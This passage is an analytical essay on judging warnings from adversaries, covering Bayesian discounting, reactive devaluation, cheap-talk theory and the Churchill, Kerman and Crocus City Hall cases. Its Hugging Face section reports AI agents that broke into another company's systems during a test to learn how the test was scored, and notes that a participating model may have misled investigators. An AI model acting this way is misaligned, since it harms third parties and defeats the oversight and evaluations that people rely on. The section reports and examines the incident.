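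But a ranking shows only where to put effort, not how much. If the severities were 0.10 and 0.05, an honest sender would still say the agent was worse, and the receiver would still raise its estimate for the agent to 0.67. The argument also assumes that the sender's gain from each precaution doesn't depend on the facts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that small departures from this assumption do little harm to the argument, but a sender that strongly wanted precautions against a severe flaw and none against a mild one might need a different comparison.

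### Churchill's message to Stalin

In late March 1941, Winston Churchill read an intelligence report that three German armoured divisions had started moving from Romania towards southern Poland after Yugoslavia joined Germany's alliance. The Germans reversed the move when a coup overthrew the Yugoslav government. Churchill concluded that Hitler intended to invade the Soviet Union. Britain was at war with Germany, while the Soviet Union still had a non-aggression pact with Germany.

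On April 3, Churchill wrote a message to Stalin and told the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, to deliver it in person. It described the troop movement and its reversal, and ended: "Your Excellency will readily appreciate the significance of these facts." It did not mention an invasion. Churchill later explained that he had kept it short and cryptic, hoping to catch Stalin's attention.

The message attributed the information to "a trusted agent", but the information came from decrypted German Enigma messages, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's record of the telegram (1941). Britain could not reveal this without risking its best source. The United States faced a similar problem decades later when it warned Russia and Iran of terrorist attacks.

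Cripps objected to Churchill's message. On April 11, 1941, he had sent Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, a long letter urging Moscow to help open a Balkan front against Germany. He feared that such a short fragment, with no explanation or request, would weaken the letter's effect. Churchill insisted, and Cripps sent the message to Vyshinsky on April 19, 16 days after Churchill had written it. Vyshinsky confirmed a few days later that Stalin had received it.

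London had meant the message to come with advice. A follow-up telegram of April 5, also in the Churchill Archives Centre, suggested that Stalin should begin defensive preparations and seek allies. Cripps left out any commentary because he thought it would repeat what he had already said. Moscow therefore received Britain's request first and its evidence eight days later, with no explicit link between them. Taken literally, the evidence was even mildly reassuring, since it indicated that the tanks had turned back.

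Stalin did not act on the warning. On June 13, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that rumours of war with Germany were a "clumsy propaganda manoeuvre" by the two countries' enemies. Germany invaded nine days later and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground.

Churchill thought that prompt delivery and direct contact with Stalin might have saved some of those aircraft. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky reappraised Churchill's account in *Churchill's Warning to Stalin* (1986). His later book, *Grand Delusion*, plays down the warning and gives evidence of why Stalin rejected it, according to *Review Grand Delusion* (2013). Britain had an obvious motive to warn Stalin whether or not Hitler planned to attack, because it would have gained from a quarrel between Germany and the Soviet Union. By Churchill's account, the United States sent Moscow more precise information, which was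 no more effective. Clearer wording might have prevented a misunderstanding, but it probably would not have overcome Stalin's distrust.

### A checklist for wording a warning

Churchill's message gave the facts but left out his conclusion, how sure he was and what he wanted Stalin to do. A sender can avoid those gaps by covering four points, illustrated here with the hospital case:

1. What it observed, separate from what it infers. "Our company's agent opened patient records at two of your hospitals at 2:10 p.m." is an observation. "It will probably spread to others" is an inference. The observation should be as exact as possible, especially if the receiver can check it.
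2. How confident it is. "We are certain about the two hospitals and think there is a 60% chance that it has entered more" is better than "we are very concerned". If the rival would not believe an exact figure, the sender should use a grade whose meaning both sides have agreed, and it should say which danger is worse if there are several.
3. What it is withholding, and why. "We have server logs but can't share them, because they would show how the model works" tells the receiver that the gap is deliberate. Leaving out a source is safer than inventing one, since a rival that discovers a false detail has reason to doubt the rest.
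4. What it wants the receiver to do, and by when. "Disconnect these two hospitals within the hour" should come before "consider taking your data centres offline", and the sender should admit that it would benefit from the second request.

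## Judging a warning from an adversary

A carefully worded warning may still be false. To decide how far to believe one, the receiver needs three estimates:

1. How likely was the danger before the warning arrived?
2. If the danger is real, how likely is this sender to give this warning?
3. If there is no danger, how likely is the sender to give it anyway?

Suppose that before the call, the officials in the hospital case put the chance of a dangerous agent being in their networks at 10%. They think the rival would warn them 90% of the time if the agent were there, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the rival would like their data centres offline. Over 1,000 such evenings, the rival would give 90 warnings on the 100 evenings when the agent was there and 540 on the 900 when it wasn't. Only 90 of the 630 warnings would be true, so the call should raise the officials' belief from 10%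 to about 14%.

If the rival would give false warnings on only 5% of the 900 harmless evenings, 45 warnings would be false. Then 90 of the 135 warnings would be true, and the same call should raise belief in the hazard to 67%. An official who barely changes her mind after an alarming message from a rival may therefore be reasoning well. This is *rational discounting*, believing a warning less because the sender would have an interest in giving it even if it were false.

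The third estimate deserves the most attention. If the less reliable sender never missed a real danger, its warnings would raise belief to 16% rather than 14%. If it instead halved its false warnings, belief would rise to 25%. The first estimate also matters, and officials in a hurry may forget it. If only one evening in 100 were dangerous, even the more reliable sender's warning would raise belief to only about 15%.

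Often the receiver doesn't know which kind of sender it faces. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it should average their false-warning rates, which gives 32.5%, and then apply Bayes' rule. The result is 24%. Averaging 14% and 67% instead would give about 40%, which is too high because the less reliable sender calls much more often, so a call is itself a sign that the receiver is dealing with that sender.

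The receiver also needs to estimate a separate false-warning rate for each claim in a call. The same sender can have a rate of 60% for a general threat to the data centres and 5% for a detail that the hospitals' technicians could soon disprove.

### When distrust goes too far

A receiver may discount a claim merely because an adversary made it, beyond what the adversary's incentives justify. The psychologist Lee Ross discusses this extra discount, called *reactive devaluation*, in his chapter *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). Suppose the evidence supports a false-warning rate of 5%, so an official should give the warning a 67% chance of being true, but she gives it 30%. She is treating the sender as if it gave false warnings 23% of the time. Her colleagues can ask which past warnings or motives support that figure. If she has none, part of her discount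 probably comes from dislike of the adversary.

Constance Stillinger, Ross and colleagues ran the early experiments in the 1980s. In one, they asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of pedestrians thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80% when the researchers attributed it to unnamed analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

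In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) used real peace plans and changed only the supposed author. In the first study, Israeli Jews rated a plan written by Israel's own government less favourably when they thought it was Palestinian. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan less favourably when they thought the other side had written it.

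The second study also found this pattern within one side. Jewish hawks thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The same problem may arise with a warning between governments if the receiving country's opposition distrusts its own leaders for passing it on.

The third study examined whether people read the same terms differently depending on who supposedly wrote them. If they do, some of the discount may come from ambiguous wording. An official might think "take your systems offline" means a few servers when an ally says it and a whole industry when a rival does. A request that names the servers leaves less room for different readings.

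These experiments concern proposals, whereas a warning is a claim of fact. People may find it easier to dislike a rival's plan than to disbelieve a rival's report of a virus. Reactive devaluation probably affects warnings to some extent, but the peace-plan results don't show how much.

### Is the author's name evidence?

The main objection to these studies is that knowing who made a proposal helps people judge it. Most pedestrians can't judge how a missile cut would affect the balance between two arsenals. They can reasonably assume that Gorbachev would not propose a plan that hurt the Soviet Union, and that a plan good for Moscow may be bad for Washington. An Israeli who mistakes an Israeli plan for a Palestinian one is also reasoning from false information that the experimenters supplied. The drop in ratings could therefore reflect sensible inference, bias or both.

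Another of Stillinger and Ross's experiments partly answers the objection. Students who wanted Stanford University to sell its shares in companies operating in South Africa compared two partial concessions, an immediate sale of some shares and a deadline for selling the rest. When the students heard that the university was about to set the deadline, 85% called the immediate sale the bigger concession. When they heard that it was about to make the immediate sale, only 40% did. Both concessions came from the university, so its identity can't explain the difference. But the students might still have inferred from its choice which concession it found easier to make.

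Unlike the truth of an unverifiable warning, the value of a money offer is clear to anyone. *Does Competition Really Bring Out the Worst?* reports an experiment in which 50 male football fans accepted or refused offers of money from fans of their own and other teams. A refusal left both players with nothing. The more distant and hostile the other fan's team was, the more often the men refused. When the teams were in competition, the men refused many more of the fairly generous offers from outsiders and accepted more of the unfair offers from fans of their own team.

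The money was worth the same whoever offered it, so the men who refused were not rationally discounting the offers. They may still have judged the offers correctly, since a man may knowingly give up a few euros to deprive a rival fan of more. Such spite matters less when a government is judging whether a virus exists, although it may matter when the government decides whether to cooperate.

A cleaner experiment would ask people to estimate the probability of a danger and pay them for accuracy, so that spite would not affect their answers. Each participant would see a sender's record, for example 90 warnings on 100 dangerous days and 45 on 900 harmless ones. The experimenters would independently vary whether the sender gained from a false alarm and whether participants thought of it as an adversary. If only the sender's gain changed the estimates, the participants would be discounting rationally.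 If an adversary's warning led to lower estimates than a neutral country's with the same record and gain, the difference would be reactive devaluation. The experimenters would also have to check that participants believed the record, since someone who suspected the adversary of doctoring it would have a reason to discount the warning further.

Reassurances deserve more trust when the sender gains from alarm, which gives governments another way to test their own judgment. In the hospital case, an evening without a call from the less reliable sender should lower belief from 10% to under 3%. If officials dismiss the rival's reassurances as well as its alarms, its motive to exaggerate can't explain why. They may dislike the rival, or they may think it is too incompetent to know the facts.

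Current arguments about talking to China mix specific motives with general distrust. In May 2026, Semafor asked American senators about a planned dialogue with Beijing on AI. Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought intellectual property theft was likely. An official can use the fear of theft to judge a warning because it identifies something Beijing could gain. It is a reason to doubt a Chinese warning that comes with a request to see how an American model works, but hardly a reason to doubt one that gives the address of an infected server. A general view that China is untrustworthy doesn't distinguish between these warnings, and a general view in Beijing that American proposals are traps has the same problem.

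### The warning to Iran

The United States has twice in recent years warned an adversary of a terrorist attack that then took place. It gave both warnings under a policy called the *duty to warn*, which applies even to hostile countries.

On January 3, 2024, bombs killed 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman at a ceremony commemorating General Qasem Soleimani, whom an American drone strike had killed four years earlier. The attackers came from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. Three weeks later, American officials said they had privately warned Iran before the attack.

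In Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024), an American official says the warning concerned a terrorist threat "within Iranian borders". That alone would have given the police little to act on, but officials told The Washington Post that the intelligence was specific enough that it might have helped Iran disrupt the bombings. The accounts also conflict on timing. Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of Tehran, reports that the warning came more than a week before the attack. The Washington Post places it in January, which would have left Iran two days at most.

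The two countries have no diplomatic relations, and the official who spoke to the Associated Press did not explain how the message reached Tehran, according to The Independent. These accounts also do not show who in Iran received it or what they did with it. The broadcaster accuses Iran in its headline of ignoring the warning, but an attack can succeed even when the police have taken a warning seriously.

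An Iranian official could have had reasons both to believe the warning and to doubt it. ISIS-K was an enemy of both countries, and Washington had no obvious use for extra Iranian policing. But relations were very bad, and Bertrand's *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack* reports that American officials blamed Iran for a recent rise in militia attacks on US personnel. The public accounts don't say whether the warning mentioned the ceremony. If it did, Tehran might also have suspected that Washington wanted fewer people to attend, since the ceremony was for a general the US had killed.

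Iran's retaliation doesn't show whether Tehran had believed the American warning before the attack. Terrorism Monitor's *Iran Attacks Non-ISKP Targets in Retaliation for Kerman Bombing* describes strikes on targets that did not belong to ISIS-K. Tehran may have blamed others for the bombing, or it may have had other enemies it wanted to hit.

### The warning to Russia

The public record is much fuller for the attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow, where gunmen killed more than 140 people on March 22, 2024. The Washington Post reports that American intelligence passed its information to Russia the day before the US embassy's public alert of March 7. In the alert, the embassy warned of imminent plans to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid such gatherings for 48 hours. Brucker (2024), an American diplomat in Vienna, dates both the transfer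 of information and the alert a day later in the statement *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow*.

The private U.S. warning to Russia named ISIS-K, according to *Why Russia's Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). American officials told The Washington Post that it also named Crocus City Hall as a potential target, and one said it included a plan to attack a synagogue. The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* adds that the warning was imprecise about timing but suggested an attack within days.

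Moscow seems to have acted at first. The day after it received the information, the FSB, Russia's security service, announced that it had prevented an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. A 15-year-old who worked in the concert hall's cloakroom later said that soon after March 7 managers had told staff about a possible attack, and that security checks had become stricter and now involved dogs.

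The 48 hours passed without an attack. On March 19, President Putin told senior FSB officers that the Western warnings were "outright blackmail" meant to frighten and destabilise Russian society. Washington Examiner's *Putin tells FSB intelligence agents to hunt down ‘traitors’* (2024) reports that he also asked for much more counterterrorism work in the same speech. However, he was thinking mainly of Ukraine. The gunmen attacked three days later and met no significant resistance. Specialised police took more than an hour to arrive and waited at least another 30 minutes before going in.

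Sergei Naryshkin, Russia's head of foreign intelligence, then complained that the warning was too general to let Russia fully identify the attackers. Newsweek's *Putin Faces Fresh Embarrassment Over Terror Failure* reports a similar complaint from the head of the FSB. Naryshkin's complaint doesn't strictly contradict the American account, because a warning can name a building without naming the gunmen. But the claim that it named the building comes from unnamed officials. Brucker, speaking on the record, called the information clear and detailed but mentioned only large gatherings and concerts in Moscow.

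The sequence fits several explanations. Russia may have discounted the warning rationally. It was at war with a country the United States was arming, and the alert came a week before a presidential election, when a scare about public gatherings could have embarrassed the Kremlin. Reactive devaluation would have produced much the same response. In 2017 and 2019 Putin had thanked the United States for information that helped stop attacks in St Petersburg, so American warnings had a good record. But the war had changed both America's motives and Russian feelings about America, so the change in Putin's tone doesn't show which mattered.

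Disbelief may not have been the main problem. Putin's speech was meant for a public audience, and the FSB may have privately taken the warning more seriously than he did. The Washington Post describes Russia's security services as consumed by the war in Ukraine. Some American officials also guessed that the services relaxed when nothing happened in the days after March 7.

Relaxing completely would have been a mistake. Suppose the FSB had put the chance of a real plot at 67% and thought real plotters had an even chance of striking within the 48 hours. After two quiet days, its estimate of the chance of a real plot should have fallen to 50%. A warning can also delay the attack it predicts. Brucker suggests that the embassy's alert might have deterred ISIS-K from attacking on March 8. Nobody can confirm this, but an FSB analyst would have had to allow for it. For the same reason, a sender's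 record of false alarms may look worse than it is. Brucker says the United States had given Russia many warnings about various threats since September 2023, and some may have been true even though no attack followed.

The sender also risked being blamed for the attack. PolitiFact rebutted social media claims that the advance warning proved American involvement, and Brucker accused Kremlin officials of spreading similar allegations about the United States and Ukraine.

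Kerman and Crocus City Hall therefore don't show which mechanism was at work, and neither does Stalin's dismissal of Churchill's message in 1941. To tell the mechanisms apart, a historian would need the receiver's internal estimates from before the attack and its estimates for similar warnings from friendly countries.

### When to act on a warning you distrust

A government can think a warning is probably false and still be right to act on it. Let p be its belief that the danger is real, D the damage the danger would do, C the cost of a precaution, and e the share of the damage that the precaution would prevent. Doing nothing costs pD on average. Taking the precaution costs C + p(1 − e)D, because some damage may still get through. The precaution is the better choice when

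p > C/(eD)

In the earlier hospital case, the damage would be $30 million a day, and disconnecting would prevent all of it for $10 million. Disconnecting is therefore better than doing nothing when belief is above 33%. The hospitals could instead block outside connections and keep their internal systems running. If this cost $1.8 million a day and prevented half the damage, it would be better than doing nothing when belief is above 12%.

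| Belief that the danger is real | Average daily cost of doing nothing | Average daily cost of blocking outside connections | Average daily cost of disconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (before any warning) | $3.0 million | $3.3 million | $10 million |
| 14% (after a warning from the less reliable sender) | $4.3 million | $3.9 million | $10 million |
| 67% (after a warning from the more reliable sender) | $20.0 million | $11.8 million | $10 million |

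The distrusted warning raises belief by only four percentage points, but that is enough to justify blocking. Disconnecting is better than blocking only if belief exceeds 55%. A precaution worth taking at a belief of 10% should be in place before any warning arrives.

Acting on distrusted warnings is expensive even when it is the right decision. Over 100 such evenings, the less reliable sender issues 63 warnings, 54 of them false. Blocking on those 54 evenings costs $97 million and prevents no damage. Blocking on the other nine costs $16 million and prevents $135 million of damage, so the receiver saves about $22 million overall.

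That small advantage disappears if the sender learns to exploit it. If the sender gains whenever the receiver blocks, it has a reason to call more often. Once it calls on more than 73% of harmless evenings, the receiver's belief that the hazard is real falls below 12% after a call, and blocking is no longer worthwhile. The receiver can protect itself by choosing precautions that don't benefit the sender, such as blocking connections at the hospitals while leaving the data centres running.

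Extra guards at a Moscow concert hall would not have benefited the United States either. Suppose, again with invented figures, that guards and dogs cost $50,000 a day at each hall and have a 20% chance of stopping an attack, and that the government values stopping one at $500 million. They are worth paying for if the chance of an attack on that hall is above 0.05% a day. A distrustful official might think a warning about one named hall had only a 10% chance of being right. Spread evenly over 100 days, that is a risk of 0.1% a day, so the official would keep the guards there throughout. If the warning said only "concerts in Moscow" and the city had 50 such halls, even an official who thought it 67% likely to be right would estimate a risk of just 0.013% a day for each hall, too low to justify guards. In this example, the decision to guard a hall depends more on whether the Americans named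 it than on how much the Russians trusted them.

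## Cross-checking a warning against other observers

An official who doubts a rival's warning can ask who else would know if it were true. In the hospital case, that might be the company whose agent escaped, or a third country whose hospitals run the same software. How much another observer's report helps depends on whether the observer has its own evidence and what it wants the receiver to do.

### Adding up several warnings

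The less reliable sender in the earlier example warned on 90% of dangerous evenings and 60% of harmless ones. Its warning therefore multiplied the odds of danger by 1.5, from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raised belief in the danger from 10% to 14%. If an independent source with the same ratio of warning rates also warns, the odds rise to 2.25:9, and belief rises to 20%.

Now suppose the only warning comes from the AI company, which admits that its agent is loose in the hospitals. The admission could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so the company is unlikely to make it without good reason. If the company is 12 times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds that the danger is real become 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. The receiver would need six independent warnings from the weaker kind of source to reach about the same probability.

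| What the receiver hears | Combined ratio | Belief that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| One warning from a source with a ratio of 1.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| The same warning, repeated by another source | 1.5 | 14% |
| Two such warnings, with an even chance that one merely repeats the other | 1.8 | 17% |
| Two such warnings, independent of each other | 2.25 | 20% |
| One warning from a source that loses by being believed | 12 | 57% |
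| A warning from one source with a ratio of 1.5, and silence from another that was also watching | 0.375 | 4% |

Silence from a source that often gives false alarms can outweigh another source's warning, but only if the silent source was in a position to see the danger.

For this calculation, two sources are independent if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two embassies that read the same intelligence report aren't independent. Two governments with separate evidence can also fail to be independent if both gain when the receiver's data centres stop. Both may be tempted to exaggerate at the same times when there is no real hazard, such as when the data centres are training an important model.

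### Two senders who both want alarm

The sources discussed so far warn out of fixed habit, but senders in a cheap-talk model choose what to say, and a second sender affects how far the first can mislead the receiver. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a receiver who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the facts exactly, and the second hears what the first said. No equilibrium reveals the whole truth to the receiver. If both experts want a stronger response than the receiver would choose, consulting both is no better than consulting one.

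The trouble comes from senders speaking in turn. Suppose 30 systems are in danger, and two senders, who each want the receiver to take 40 offline, report privately at the same time. The receiver acts on the lower figure. If one sender says 30, the other can't raise the response by saying 40 and doesn't want to lower it, so it gains nothing by lying. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that an equilibrium with full disclosure always exists when both biases point the same way, even if neither sender could convey any information alone.

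The rule fails if the senders speak in turn, because the later sender hears the earlier one say 40 and gains by saying 40 too.

Cross-checking also fails if the senders agree on a story beforehand. They can even coordinate without communicating, because a sender that expects the other to add ten systems to its count gains by adding ten to its own. If observation is noisy and each sender's estimate is off by a few systems, two honest reports will usually differ, and each sender knows that its own figure may be the lower one. Adding a little to that figure will then sometimes raise the response, so the senders start to exaggerate.

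Questioning observers separately also keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study experts who speak one after another and learn from those before them. As the evidence builds up, later experts stop adding information, even though the listener is still uncertain. A fifth government that endorses a warning after four others have done so may therefore add no information.

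Speaking in turn can be better, however. In *Sequential Communication*, Evans and Reiche analyse a choice among three decisions, with one biased and one unbiased expert. In their model, the decision maker always does best by having the experts speak publicly in turn, and may even prefer a second biased expert to the unbiased one.

### Two senders who want opposite things

Krishna and Morgan find that a second expert helps when the two are biased in opposite directions. If the experts can also rebut each other in a longer debate, the receiver may learn everything they know.

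The earlier figures can illustrate the benefit. The callers want ten more systems offline than the danger justifies, and a third country, whose companies rent computers in the receiver's data centres, wants ten fewer. The callers speak first and say only whether the severity is above 0.2. The third country then says whether it is above 0.8. The receiver disconnects 10 systems if both answers are no, 50 if only the callers say yes, and 90 if both say yes.

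At a severity of 0.2, the callers want 30 systems offline, halfway between 10 and 50. At a severity of 0.8, the third country wants 70, halfway between 50 and 90. Neither gains by lying, whether the severity is above or below its boundary. Because the callers are precise about slight dangers and the third country about severe ones, the receiver's expected loss is 0.019, compared with 0.031 if it listened to only one of them, and its typical error falls from about 18 systems to about 14.

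If the two report at the same time, full disclosure is possible in theory, as long as their biases add up to no more than half the scale. But to deter lies, the receiver must respond strangely to conflicting reports. Suppose the callers say 60 and the third country says 50. The callers, if they are lying, would welcome any response between 50 and 70, and the third country, if it is lying, would welcome any response between 40 and 60. To disappoint whichever one lied, the receiver has to disconnect at most 40 systems or at least 70, even though the reports were 50 and 60.

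No sensible official would do that, and honest observers with imperfect instruments often disagree this much. Ambrus and Takahashi examine the case where a small disagreement can cause only a small change in the response. In many two-dimensional problems, full disclosure is then impossible, however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction.

### Asking each sender about something different

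A receiver with several questions can sometimes avoid these conflicts. Suppose the callers would gain if the receiver's data centres went offline, but have no reason to mislead it about the hospitals. Another country sells hospital software and would gain from a hospital shutdown, but has no such interest in the data centres. The receiver can ask the callers only about the hospitals and the other country only about the data centres, so that neither answer affects the shutdown its sender would gain from. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that with more than one sender and more than one dimension, full disclosure is generically possible, however large the conflict of interest.

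The method also works when a sender's interests don't correspond to a single question. Suppose the callers gain equally from every system that goes offline, while the other country gains only from hospital precautions. The receiver asks the other country how many systems to disconnect in total, and asks the callers how many of those are in hospitals. If the honest answers are 60 and 40, it disconnects 40 systems in hospitals and 20 in data centres. If the callers said 50 instead, the receiver would disconnect ten more hospital systems and ten fewer data-centre systems, and the callers would gain nothing because the total would still be 60. If the other country said 70, the receiver would disconnect ten more data-centre systems, which wouldn't benefit that country.

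Cross-checking works only if the two senders want different things. If each sender gains the same amount whichever system goes offline, both will report honestly how the hazard is divided among the systems, but neither will be honest about the total hazard.

Cross-checking is also harder when the possible answers are limited. Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. She asks an analyst who favours education how much to spend on the military, and one who favours the military how much to spend on education. Their two figures may add up to more than the whole budget. She then knows that somebody lied but not who, and may have no response that would have deterred both. Full disclosure is impossible when the biases are large and point in clearly different directions. Under mild conditions, some information can still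 get through unless the biases are exactly opposed.

Noise does more damage when the questions are related. If severe trouble in the hospitals usually means trouble in the data centres, a receiver that doesn't fully trust the other country's reading will also use what the callers said about the hospitals, which gives the callers a reason to exaggerate about the hospitals after all.

Collusion defeats the method, because each sender controls the answer that the other cares about. The callers can agree to exaggerate the threat to the hospitals if the other country exaggerates the threat to the data centres, so both get what they want.

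Laboratory subjects learn less than the theory allows. In an experiment by Vespa and Wilson (2016) with several senders and several dimensions, receivers learned the whole truth in some settings but usually only part of it.

### A third state that takes sides

In these models only the receiver acts on a message. When several states are listening, a statement can also gain credibility from its effect on a third state. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) considers a powerful state that promises to fight for a weaker one, its protégé. The promise is cheap talk and could be a bluff. But the protégé hears it too, and may demand more from its adversary. If the adversary refuses, the powerful state has to fight or abandon its protégé. A state that isn't willing to fight therefore has good reason not to make the promise, so the adversary can believe it even when it is made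 privately.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the protégé holds 40% of a disputed territory, that the winner of a war would take all of it, and that each side's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the territory's value. The protégé's chance of winning is 30% alone and 70% with help. Fighting alone is worth 20% to the protégé, which is less than it already has, and fighting with help is worth 60%. The adversary would get 20% from fighting both states, so it would rather fight than give up everything, and the promise of help creates a real risk of war.

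If help raised the protégé's chance to 95%, the adversary would give up the whole territory instead of fighting. The third state could then promise help without any risk of having to provide it, so the promise would carry no information. Trager concludes that such promises are informative only when the third state is strong enough, but not too strong, and its interests are close enough to the protégé's.

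A government that vouches for an ally's hazard warning may be in a similar position. If its support would encourage the ally to cut the rival's network connections, the government risks being drawn into the quarrel, so it will hesitate to support a warning it thinks is false. If its support would not change what the ally does, the endorsement is much weaker evidence that the warning is true.

### Who saw what in the Hugging Face attack

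Several observers published what they knew about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which makes it a good case for comparing observers. They were firms and research groups, not rival states. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, so both companies had reasons for accuracy that a government may not have.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) said that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model had taken them. It guessed, incorrectly, that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight one without any.

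OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer worried about its data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour by agents in a test, but nobody saw a link to the attack. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21.

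The match was strong evidence because the two companies had collected their records separately, at opposite ends of the attack. They also needed to compare only a few details to find it. Rival governments might be able to do this too, since one can ask whether a particular credential or account appears in the other's records without asking for the records themselves.

| Observer | What it could see | What it could not see | Did its account run against its interest? |
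|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The attacker's actions on its own systems | Which model was attacking, and who was running it | Yes in admitting the breach, no in saying that its public models were unharmed |
| OpenAI | Its agents' records and its own systems | The link to the attack, until it compared notes with Hugging Face | Yes on responsibility, less so on motive |
| METR and Redwood Research | Agents' transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI's systems directly, and events outside the agreed dates | Yes where they contradicted OpenAI, whose cooperation they needed |

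OpenAI's admission is the strongest evidence of who did it, since a company has little reason to accept blame for somebody else's attack. It is less admirable because Hugging Face already had the OpenAI server's name and silence might not have protected OpenAI for long, but that doesn't make it less credible. Other parts of the July announcement were less damaging to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) said that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving a test, which sounds better than malice, and that the attack involved state-of-the-art capabilities, which is nearly a boast. The August report contained the more damaging admission that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on duty had traced it to the same kind of test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

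METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI provided this material and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says the report notes any other important removals. The researchers could not question the main model involved. There was too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they said they could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

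METR also disclosed its own interests. It depends on good relations with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators. It says these concerns affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but not its conclusions. METR had also been calling for independent researchers to conduct or review such investigations, according to The Decoder, so it had a reason to present this one as a useful precedent.

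The evidence came from OpenAI, so the investigation does little to confirm OpenAI's account of whose agents they were. It adds more on why they acted, because a reviewer that depends on a company's goodwill is more believable when it contradicts the company. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

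Much of the apparent confirmation came from reports that repeated other sources. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is METR's report posted on another website. OpenAI's August report drew partly on the METR investigation, so the points they agree on may come from a single source. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) relayed Hugging Face's announcement. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) took the dates of discovery from OpenAI.

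One source can also contain both new evidence and repetition. *Dead drops in public*, a security vendor's article in SC Media, describes files the vendor collected through its own monitoring during eight and a half hours of the roughly 108-hour attack. Those files are separate evidence, but the article's account of the start of the attack mostly repeats what the two companies had published.

Even separate, honest accounts left gaps that only another observer could fill. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that the exact dates of the attack came from Hugging Face, while OpenAI named the software its agents had used to reach the internet. For four days in July, nobody could have given a full account. A government that suffered such an attack from abroad might have spent those days suspecting a hostile state.

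### How to cross-check a warning

An official with only an hour or two can still make a start on the following steps, shown here for the hospital case.

1. List everyone who would have seen the danger if it were real. The hospitals' technicians, their network provider, the AI company and other countries with the same hospital software all belong on the list. Note who was watching and has reported nothing.
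2. Trace each account back to its evidence. Ask "Did you see this yourself, or did somebody tell you?" and put the question to each observer separately, before they compare answers. Accounts that lead back to the same log or the same phone call count as one.
3. Write down what each observer would gain or lose if the receiver believed it. Do this for each claim, because the network provider may have no stake in the data centres but a strong wish to avoid blame for the hospitals. Two observers with the same motive add less than two with opposite motives.
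4. Seek out the observer with the most to lose by confirming the warning, which here is probably the AI company. Ask it something narrow that it can answer without handing over its secrets, such as whether its agent used a particular account at 2:10 p.m. If it says yes, that is worth more than several allies of the callers repeating the alarm.

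## Using neutral mediators and deliberate noise

Even when nobody else can confirm a warning in time, a third party with no evidence about the hazard and no power over either state can make the warning more informative. This *mediator* hears the sender's report in confidence and gives the receiver a recommendation, using a partly random rule that both sides know. The sender therefore can't be sure what response its report will bring, and this uncertainty can lead a sender that would otherwise exaggerate to tell the truth.

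### A messenger that sometimes gets lost

The game theorist Roger Myerson illustrated the idea in his textbook *Game Theory* (1991) with a messenger that may get lost. In a version with invented figures, the hazard in the hospital case calls for disconnecting either 20 systems or 80, with even odds, and the callers always want 35 more than the danger justifies. If the receiver believed them, reporting a minor hazard would get 20 systems disconnected and reporting a serious one would get 80. When the hazard is minor, the callers want 55, which is closer to 80 than to 20, so they lie. The receiver therefore learns nothing from the call and disconnects 50 systems every time, which is always 30 too many or too few.

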